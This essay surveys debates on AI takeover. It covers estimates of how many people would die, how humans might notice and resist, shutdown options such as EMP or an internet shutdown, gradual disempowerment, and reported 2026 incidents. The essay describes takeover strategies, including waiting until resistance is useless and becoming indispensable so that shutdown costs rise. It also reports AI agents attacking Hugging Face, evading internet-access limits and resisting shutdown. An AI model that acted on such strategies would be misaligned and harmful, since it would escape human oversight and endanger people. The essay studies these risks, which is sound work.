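An AI at war with another AI could lose more by sparing people than an AI with no rivals would. An AI with no rivals loses almost nothing by waiting a month, because nobody else will take the galaxies in the meantime. But suppose two hostile AI systems have equally large industries, each of which doubles every month. If one pauses for a month to keep the Earth habitable, its rival's industry will be twice as large as its own when it starts again, and it may lose the war.

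In that race, people could die even if neither AI wants to kill them. Heat and pollution from their factories could ruin the climate, and either might seize farmland to keep the other from taking it first. Christiano considers such climate damage more plausible and more important than a Dyson sphere. Two systems that could trust each other might agree to slow down and protect people with almost no loss to either, so the danger comes from their failure to agree.

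Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Such a sudden rise would make a takeover easier, but it would also remove Christiano's main reason for expecting deaths afterwards. A slower rise that left several AI systems competing might be easier for people to survive at first, but worse for them if all the systems escaped human control.

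The two also use different standards for survival. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But it might build an improved copy of humanity and discard the original, which he counts as killing people. He compares this to humans who set out to preserve nature but change it to suit their tastes, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals.

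Shulman largely agreed with Christiano. He argued that people should not try to win support by saying that everyone would almost certainly die if that claim is false, just as climate activists should not claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares answered that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people at all. The two sides hardly disagree about such an AI, but they do disagree about whether an AI would care about people at all, and whether it would care in a way that keeps actual people alive.

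### Why plenty does not buy mercy

Yudkowsky has a reply to people who think a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is

r² / (4d²)

where r is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun. This comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion, and gets $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but a stranger who asks him for it will not get it. In the same way, an AI that collected all the Sun's light would be slightly poorer if it left a gap for the Earth, and it would need some reason to accept the loss.

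The argument assumes that at least one AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks companies will make such systems because they are more useful than easygoing ones. In his example, if an OpenAI system escaped to the woods and ran on one solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also cites a test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a way to start the program and make it output the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, which is very different from wanting all of the Sun's output.

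Some readers objected to Yudkowsky's choice of Arnault as the billionaire in his example. One estimated that Arnault had given about $100 million to charity, a share of his wealth over a million times larger than the one in the example. Another replied that this did not help, because none of the money had gone to the stranger. An AI could likewise be generous and still spend nothing on humans, because it would have countless other uses for its resources. But one reader asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77. Humans would not be strangers to an AI that they had built and trained on their own writing.

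Christiano's best evidence that an AI might care about humans is that humans care about weaker creatures. In a related exchange with Soares, he argued that humans, the only example so far of a highly intelligent species, would give far more than a millionth of their resources to such creatures. AI systems also learn from human writing, and their makers reward them for being kind, or at least for seeming kind. Soares replied that there are many ways to care about a weaker creature's wishes. If people met a young alien species, they would probably teach it the meaning of friendship rather than grant whatever it wanted, and an AI might have its own ideas about how humans should develop.

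Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar position in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their answer is "Not in the way that matters." They warn that an AI that acts kindly 95 per cent of the time will not necessarily give humanity a decent share of the future, because its reasons for acting kindly may not last.

Yudkowsky is right that a large universe does not protect people by itself, but the larger it is, the less an AI would need to care about people to spare them. Human kindness shows that such concern can arise, though one species is very little evidence about how often it would arise in AI.

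### Greenblatt's estimate for each cause

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to quantify these arguments in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power, and excludes cases where they gained it through deals that they mostly honour. He counts somebody as dead if an AI rewires their brain without their informed consent and makes them a very different person. He defines extinction as a takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years.

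Greenblatt agrees with Soares that everyone would die if the AI had all the power and no reason at all to keep people alive. He then estimates how likely it is to have a reason. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The AI might be impatient, locked in a race with other AI systems, or never get around to such a minor task. People and organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to the rest of their work. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore

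0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

or about 70 per cent. The chance of survival rises a little further because the AI might care about people a great deal, or might not want fast growth. His estimates for the separate causes are:

- **Industrial growth:** a 25 per cent chance that a large share of people die, including a 15 per cent chance that everyone does. This combines resources with side effects.
- **A wish to kill people, or to change them in a way as bad as death:** an 8 per cent chance of many deaths, and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. An AI might acquire such a wish because people were so prominent in its training.
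- **The takeover itself:** if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, about 25 per cent of people die on average, with a 5 per cent chance that everyone does. This includes killings that help the AI to keep power, and failed attempts by other AI systems.

If the three causes are independent, the chance of extinction is

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22

which Greenblatt puts at about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. Adding the two gives

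0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

so on average about half of humanity dies. This average covers very different outcomes, from hardly any deaths to extinction.

Even if people survived, their lives could be grim. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Destroying the oceans and wildlife and keeping people in shelters would take even less, and scanning their brains and running them as software would take less still. An AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might choose one of these last two options.

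### How much depends on one guess

The 85 per cent matters more than any other number in the estimate, and it is very uncertain. When somebody asked Greenblatt where it came from, he guessed that about 60 per cent of the case rested on trade, meaning that somebody else would make it worth the AI's while to spare people, and 40 per cent on the AI's own kindness. The trading partners he has in mind include aliens whom the AI might meet later. One reader of the Redwood Research post accepted the general argument but put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With 12 per cent in place of 85, the calculation gives

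0.12 × (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.10

and industrial growth would kill most people in roughly nine takeovers out of ten.

Another reader, commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, doubted that a slight preference would lead to even a slight sacrifice. Somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. Likewise, a billionth of the reachable universe might be several galaxies, and an AI that preferred them to the Earth would take them. Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of concern that makes an agent willing to give up a small share of what it has, however rich it becomes. People often behave like this. Even someone who wants to do as much good as possible would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

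Readers also argued about whether killing people would help an AI to win. Greenblatt noted that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, because violence provokes resistance. One reader replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, which an AI might not. Another thought that killing most people early would make the rest of an AI's plan much simpler. Greenblatt pointed to *AI 2027*, in which the AI was gaining power anyway, so mass killing at any earlier stage would only have risked a stronger response. He also asked how much an AI would gain by killing 90 per cent of people instead of 30 per cent. The question matters because an AI would not need to kill people in remote villages to defeat governments.

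### Levin's two clusters

The researcher John Clark Levin expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. In his overall estimate, which does not assume that a takeover happens, superintelligence has

- a 63 per cent chance of killing less than 1 per cent of people,
- an 8 per cent chance of killing between 1 and 99 per cent, and
- a 29 per cent chance of killing everyone, or leaving a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions.

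Levin gives several reasons why the middle outcome is unlikely. An AI would have to be powerful and hostile to just the right degree to kill about half of humanity. People would fight desperately if they saw the oceans about to boil, so the AI would either lose or have to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, after which deaths can rise very quickly. Levin also compares extermination to plane accidents, most of which kill nobody. Among those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board.

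Levin also doubts that an AI would carefully weigh people's lives against distant galaxies. When today's systems defy their users, he writes, they have often slipped into a confused or malicious persona. A more powerful system in such a state might kill everyone even if doing so badly harmed its own interests.

The plane comparison is weak because everybody on a plane is in the same crash, whereas humanity is spread over a planet. Disasters that strike scattered populations often kill an intermediate share of them. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. But a hostile AI, unlike a plague, could deliberately seek out the survivors. Levin's two clusters therefore seem more plausible for an AI that has already won and wants to get rid of people than for deaths during the struggle, when the AI may be unable to reach everybody and may not need to.

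From these figures, Levin calculates that about 89 per cent of people would die on average if a takeover happened. The number appears to assume that every takeover kills more than 1 per cent of people. The two deadlier outcomes together have a 37 per cent chance, and if the middle one kills half of humanity on average, the expected share of deaths is

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

If takeovers that killed hardly anyone made up 10 of the 63 percentage points in the mildest group, the result would fall to about 70 per cent. Levin and Greenblatt may therefore differ partly because they define a takeover differently.

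### The figures side by side

MacAskill thinks that if AI disempowered humanity, the species would have a better than even chance of surviving past 2100, and perhaps a chance of 80 per cent or more. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

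| Who | Outcome | Assuming | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Billions of deaths | AI takeover | About 50% |
| Greenblatt | Extinction within 300 years | Takeover by misaligned AI | About 25% |
| Greenblatt | Average share of people who die | Takeover by misaligned AI | About 50% |
| Levin | Extinction, or a tiny remnant | Nothing | 29% |
| Levin | Average share of people who die | AI takeover | About 89% |
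| MacAskill | Humans survive past 2100 | AI disempowers humanity | Over 50%, perhaps 80% or more |
| Hubinger | Extinction within a decade | Nothing | Over 10% |

Levin's 29 per cent isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 25 per cent, because Levin's figure includes the chance that no takeover happens, while Greenblatt's assumes one does. If every case of extinction in Levin's estimate follows a takeover, and takeovers make up the 37 per cent, he puts the chance of extinction or near-extinction after a takeover at 29 / 37, or about 78 per cent. Hubinger's figure also depends on how likely a takeover is. If AI could cause extinction only by taking over, and a takeover led to extinction a quarter of the time, a 10 per cent chance of extinction would require a 40 per cent chance of a takeover.

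All of these numbers are judgements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a description of such estimates as a "gut feeling". Greenblatt has revised his estimate both down and up. In the discussion of Soares's post, he at first put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about a third. He later lowered his estimate that more than 99 per cent of people would die to perhaps 20 per cent, which implies an even lower chance of extinction, and in 2025 he gave 25 per cent. He calls his notes low-effort and thinks moderate disagreements about the numbers should not change what anyone does, since a takeover would be terrible even if most people survived.

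### After the AI is secure

Once an AI has taken power, it no longer needs to kill people to win, though billions may be dead by then. It also has less reason to kill them as potential rivals, because a secure AI needs almost no resources to guard them. Rivalry could become a reason again if several AI systems shared power and one of them feared that people would help another.

An AI with nothing to fear from people could still kill them for resources or as a side effect of its projects. If nobody can stop it, it is free to build more, which puts more pressure on land and the climate. Security also gives it much less need to hurry, so it would sacrifice less by sparing people, but that matters only if it gives their lives some weight.

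## Whether people would notice, agree and resist

People might be able to stop an AI before it takes over, but could do little afterwards. They would have to notice the threat, agree on what it is, act together, have an effective way to stop it, and use it in time. Failure at any one of these steps could be enough to let the AI win.

If people have an 80 per cent chance of managing each step, their chance of managing all five is

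0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

They may get several tries, though. If an AI needs to make three separate grabs for power, and people have a one in three chance of defeating each, the chance that they defeat at least one is

1 − (2/3)^3 ≈ 0.70

Both calculations treat the chances as independent, which they may not be. People who got all their news through the AI could miss all three attempts for the same reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications or sources of information.

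### Noticing the threat and agreeing on what it is

An AI preparing to take over would need money, computers and helpers, which is a lot to hide. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only once a system is in use, and AI systems can make far more decisions than people can check. But people can sometimes act on a danger before they understand it. For example, an automatic limit can cut off a system that behaves oddly before anyone knows why.

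Noticing that something is wrong is also easier than knowing what it is. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played the American president's most senior security advisers. Seventeen of the fifty participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Each two-hour exercise had two parts. In the first, a huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and robots, disrupts water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the advisers learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are seizing factories.

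The participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they would treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to deter it near Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they would want China in a coalition against them. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would immediately need China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined their chance of responding correctly a week later.

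The participants found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of power and water systems. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI, but that pessimism came partly from the scenario, in which the agents had spread everywhere before anyone identified them. After a week, the scenario also gave participants a definite answer about who was to blame. A real government might have to act on a disputed answer, perhaps while the AI was producing evidence against somebody else.

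People may also disagree about what AI is before anything happens. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that people respond to their interpretation of events, which can matter as much as the events themselves. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Likewise, people who expect a dangerous AI may organise against it long before it exists. Jedlička calls a sudden social upheaval caused by such expectations a "social singularity".

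Early alarm could produce laws, protests and emergency plans while they still take little effort. It could also split people into camps for and against AI, with each side seeing every new incident as confirmation of what it already believed. Prominent AI researchers who look at the same systems already range from very optimistic to very pessimistic.

### Whether people would fight together

Levin expects people to fight desperately if they see what is coming, and so doubts that billions would die passively as a side effect of an AI's industry. For that to happen, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care about people enough to avoid killing them while taking power, but not enough to mind killing them by accident afterwards.

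If he is right, an AI has two sensible ways to proceed. It can destroy people's ability to resist before they use it, which requires enormous power from the start. Or it can avoid provoking resistance until resistance would be useless, as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*. An AI that lacked that power but provoked people too early would risk a war it could lose.

But desperate people don't always unite. Kokotajlo, in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), describes three small European forces that beat far larger opponents in the early sixteenth century:

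- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own capital, lost control of the city, and came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised to come in peace, seized the emperor at their first meeting, and then gave orders through him.
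- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, set out to control trade in the Indian Ocean by capturing its main ports. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if it knows little about the place and its members are quarrelling. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought one another. So an AI might win without astonishing weapons. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't, in which the side with advisers wins and the advisers are in charge by the end.

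The usual objection is that disease was the main cause of the conquest, since European infections eventually killed a very large share of the population. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Mexico with the force sent to arrest Cortés, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that he still had to fight his way into a strongly defended city. Albuquerque had no help from disease.

The objection is stronger for Peru, where the epidemic came before Pizarro. Kokotajlo thinks that an empire that had lost 90 per cent of its strength would still be far stronger than a few hundred soldiers. A critic answered that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people also loses its chain of command, and therefore loses much more than 90 per cent of its strength. They disagree about how well institutions hold up in a disaster, which matters just as much for an AI that attacks during a pandemic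 or a war.

Albuquerque's case avoids the problem of disease, but he achieved less than the other two. He took Goa and Malacca but failed to capture Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513, so he never closed the Indian Ocean to his rivals. Holding ports is also much easier than ruling an empire, especially with better ships.

A second objection is that it is misleading to say a tiny force conquered Mexico, because a very large coalition won the war. Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of Cortés's army in the final assault on the Aztec capital. Their allies had their own reasons to fight, above all resentment of Aztec rule, and many could reasonably have thought that they were using the Spaniards. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control.

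An AI could gain allies without persuading anybody to betray humanity, by helping one side in an existing human quarrel. Each ally could have a good reason to accept. But the AI would have to find such a quarrel, make itself useful, and remain more powerful than its allies after they had won. Spain needed forty years to complete its control of Peru, even with ships bringing more Spaniards. An AI could copy itself much faster than Spain could send people, but its allies could reach its computers, which would be in their buildings, whereas the Aztecs and Incas could never have reached Spain.

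People can also learn from what has happened to others. When American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, Japanese leaders already knew how Britain had defeated China. Japan went through a civil war, but it adopted foreign weapons and industry and stayed independent. It had decades to do so, and its rivals were willing to sell it what it needed.

### Whether an off switch would be enough

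If people agree to act, the obvious step is to switch the AI off. This often works. A company can disconnect a model that runs on computers it knows about, or cancel the passwords that let the model use other systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives three reasons why switching the AI off may not be enough.

Shutting down one machine may not stop a rogue AI. Vox reported in January 2026 that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI could copy itself to any servers it could reach. Stopping it might then mean shutting down much of the internet. But a leading model needs many advanced chips working together, so there would be far fewer places to search than there are computers in the world, unless the AI had found a way to run on ordinary ones.

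The second reason is dependence. If hospitals, banks and power companies rely on a system, officials may have the legal right to switch it off but not dare to. They could keep older systems ready and practise using them, but this costs money every year and seems pointless as long as nothing goes wrong.

Finally, people may find out too late. Switching off an AI does not bring back money it has spent, or undo what a factory has already built from the AI's design. If it has hired people who don't know whom they work for, they may keep following its instructions after it has been switched off.

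Some people therefore suggest drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) looks at three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone against an AI that had spread worldwide.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. The pulse could wreck electricity grids and telephone networks that people need to survive and to keep fighting. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and fire back. Nobody knows how much the pulse would damage data centres, whose buildings give some protection. Vermeer thinks that this option would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity, and that it may not be workable at all.

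Shutting down the internet would disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control, factories and armed forces. The shutdown would probably be incomplete, because the internet has many owners and alternative routes. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

The third option is to release other software against the AI. Vermeer considers programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would track it down and delete it. This option would do less damage to society than the other two, and the hunter could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI had to steal what it used. But no such tool exists, and a hunter with enough freedom to win might also escape human control.

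Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His conclusion applies to a very bad case, in which the AI has already spread or is about to. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and any attempt to deter the AI or bargain with it. These less drastic measures are probably what people would try first, and they work best before the AI has spread.

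*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper's optimistic view that engineers can protect America's essential infrastructure even against a superintelligence. If they could, the same defences would work against a government or company that used an obedient AI to seize power, and people would not have to catch every dangerous system before its release. The defences would help most against sabotage and break-ins, but would do little against an AI that a power station's owners had willingly put in control.

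### Acting while it still works

Every drastic measure has a cost, and people will have to decide whether to pay it before they are sure that the threat is real. Suppose that a shutdown costs C, and that it would prevent a loss of L if the threat is real. If q is the chance that it is real, the shutdown is worth its cost when

q > C / L

If switching off a system would do 1 per cent as much harm as a takeover, people should switch it off as soon as the chance of a takeover passes 1 per cent. If they depend on the system so heavily that switching it off would do 30 per cent as much harm, they should wait until the chance passes 30 per cent. Evidence of danger may grow over time, but dependence grows too, and an AI that understood this would have good reason to make itself useful.

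The formula also assumes that the shutdown would still work. If it has only a 50 per cent chance of working, people need to be twice as sure of the threat to justify a shutdown. The best moment to act may therefore come when the evidence is still weak and many sensible people disagree. The divided committee in *AI 2027* is in this position.

Resistance can fail if it comes too late, even when people notice the threat, agree on it and fight together, as the Incas did. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and led a large rebellion. Some years earlier, the same effort would have faced 168 men. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, and his followers gradually lost heart.

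### When there is no attack to resist

All this assumes that somebody or something is trying to take over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control for good without any AI planning it. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. The first is that people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true, is that these systems can't run without people, so they have to keep people more or less fed, educated and cooperative.

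Businesses produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because businesses need their work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses customers to companies that replace theirs. Students and employers then stop investing in skills that AI may soon have, which makes people even less competitive.

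People might not feel poorer at first. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share of it falls from 60 per cent to 6. Total wages stay the same, but workers control a much smaller share of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and note that people could even grow richer through investments or government payments while it happened. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can no longer afford necessities.

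Culture could change in a similar way. People now make most of the stories, arguments and jokes that other people hear, and they keep one another company. If AI does these things more cheaply or more attractively, the ideas that spread will be the ones AI systems produce and promote, whether or not they are good for people. Some of these ideas could spread by exploiting human weaknesses.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that got most of its money from taxing AI companies, and ran its offices and police with AI, might still be efficient, but it could ignore its citizens at much less risk. Several oil-rich states already raise little tax from their citizens and give them little say in government. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the need for taxes is not the only thing that keeps a government answerable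 to its people.

The three changes could reinforce one another. People might press the state for laws that protect their jobs, for instance, but companies that profit from AI could spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising against those laws. This is why Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate to stop the process even if they noticed it. They add that making each AI obey its owner would not be enough, because a perfectly obedient AI would still help a company replace its workers. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

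Jedlička objects that such accounts describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In his view, they include only feedback that makes matters worse, such as profits that buy political influence, and leave out feedback that slows the process, such as protest, regulation and refusal. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička thinks serious conflict over AI is likely and could slow, reverse or redirect the changes that others assume will continue.

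He is probably right that millions of people would not lose their jobs quietly. But their opposition might fail, and Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why its chances might get worse over time. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. If machines could do 90 per cent of the work, the same strike would stop only a tenth of production. People would therefore have more power to set the terms early on, when they had less reason to complain. Votes would keep their power for longer, because they count the same whether or not the voter has a job, but only if governments keep holding honest elections and can still control the companies.

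In this process, agreement is the hardest of the five steps. People may notice every change and still disagree about whether it is a loss, because each one brings cheaper goods or better services. Nobody can switch off an economy, so the remedies would be ordinary political ones, such as taxes, ownership rules and limits on what governments may hand over to machines. Governments would have to adopt them before the damage was obvious.

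### How companies and governments reacted in 2026

In 2026 people had real warnings to act on. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had probably carried it out, roughly as long as RAND's imaginary officials had to wait. In August it said it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, says the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got round limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of its next model, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

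So companies can notice a problem and stop profitable work within weeks. But each company was stopping its own systems on its own computers, and no AI was fighting to keep them running. The pauses are also a biased sample, because an AI that hid successfully would not have caused one. Competition also limited the pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting its big training run. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it no longer expected to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

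In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. The commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI covered only what a company can do alone. The agreement on speed, which would protect a cautious company from a reckless one, was still only a proposal.

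The American government sent mixed signals. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Auditors might well help people notice trouble sooner. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and Trump promised at about the same time never to "stifle" AI.

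A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for talking to China about AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The officials in RAND's exercise needed such a channel to find out quickly whether China was their attacker or a fellow victim. Neither country has yet had to rely on the new channel in such a crisis. It would help only if each government believed what the other told it, and an AI might try to prevent that, as the systems in *AI 2027* do.

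## How much depends on intelligence, and how much on capability, incentives and access

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being superintelligent. They were good at finding flaws in software, they could reach one another and the internet, and many of them had a task they could not complete honestly. A takeover might likewise depend less on an AI's intelligence than on its capabilities, access and incentives. Critics have disputed three assumptions behind the view that superior intelligence is enough: that an intelligent machine would want power, that it could use its intelligence to gain power, and that still greater intelligence would keep bringing gains.

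### Intelligence and the wish to rule

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (Zador and LeCun, Scientific American, 2019) argues that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Among primates, cleverness helped individuals rise in their group and have more offspring. But intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply them, and Zador and LeCun write that it no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. They add that animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI never went through.

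Zador and LeCun conclude from the behavior of other intelligent animals that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

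An AI could resist being shut down without wanting to dominate anybody. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot does so because it can't win games when it is switched off. The more skilled an AI is at pursuing its goals, the more likely it is to notice that money, computers or someone else's password would help.

The argument from evolution also leaves out selection by developers, who keep the versions of a model that finish their tasks and discard those that give up. This can favour persistence without any instinct for survival. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI called one of the models it was testing in July 2026 a "highly-persistent internal model".

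Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence does not by itself produce hatred or ambition, and this is a strong reason to doubt Skynet and AM as forecasts. Their optimism also assumes that intelligence will serve whatever goals people set for it. But when OpenAI set its agents a goal, they pursued it by attacking another company.

### Capability and power

A machine that had a reason to seek power would still have to get it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the word "superintelligence" hides this step, and they complain that "slippery concepts" have clouded reasoning about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they divide intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do at given tasks, and power, which is the ability to change the world around it. A very capable system might have little power, because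 people and organisations decide what it may do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of human work. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, notes that they consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

Their main example is the growth of human power since the Stone Age, which came from better tools and knowledge rather than better brains. Chapman, in *Better without AI*, makes the same point about the Industrial Revolution. A forum post, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, applies the point to politics. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept his government as legitimate, not because he out-thinks everyone else. Games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because they were designed to reward strategic reasoning.

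In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith accepts that technology, culture and trade may explain human dominance better than intelligence does, but points out that AI systems could also form groups and invent technology. He adds that people have an advantage because they control much of the process of building AI and giving it power.

One finding in the forum post supports both sides. A person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, but a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. The post attributes this difference to the benefits clever people bring to those around them. Part of the national relation probably runs the other way, because rich countries give children better food and schooling. If the post's explanation is right, a single brilliant AI might gain little from its intelligence, while a large population of cooperating AI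 systems could gain a great deal.

An AI can also use its intelligence to gain access, through hacking, persuasion or money. Often it won't need any of these, because people give authority to whatever works best. A hospital will prefer the most accurate diagnostic system, and a bank will prefer the security agent that finds the most weaknesses. Capability and power are different, but they will tend to rise together unless people deliberately keep them apart. Narayanan and Kapoor want to do so through audits, automatic cut-offs and a rule that each system gets only the access its job requires. The rule is sensible, but following it is a constant burden, and it puts a company at a disadvantage if competitors ignore it.

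### Where more intelligence stops helping

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks how much would change if AI were cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and millions of copies worked at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he thinks people should ask in the same way what a project lacks once it has plenty of intelligence. He names five limits:

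- **Speed.** Cells grow and machines run at their own pace, so some experiments take months however clever the experimenter is.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and nobody can predict them far ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and institutions change slowly.
- **Physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computing needs a minimum of energy.

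Chaos limits prediction severely. Suppose that the errors in a forecast double every d days, and that the forecast is useful until they grow from ε to Δ. It then lasts

d × log₂(Δ / ε) days

If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by only about ten days. An AI whose plan depended on predicting politics years ahead could have the same difficulty, though it would need much less foresight if it watched events and adjusted quickly.

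Economists describe inputs that depend on each other with formulas of a similar kind. Let I stand for intelligence and P for physical means, such as machines, materials and workers. A simple version makes output equal to

2 × P × I / (P + I)

If intelligence (I) and physical means (P) are both 1, output is 1. Raising I to 10 raises output to about 1.8, and no further increase in I can raise it above 2. The ceiling is always 2P, so an AI with fixed physical means soon gains almost nothing by becoming more intelligent. But if it uses its intelligence to acquire more machines, both P and the ceiling rise.

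Amodei expects other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he thinks AI will then find ways around many of them, such as by inventing laboratory methods to replace slow experiments on animals. He also thinks insight is scarcer than people suppose. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took about 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes. He believes discoveries this important could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers.

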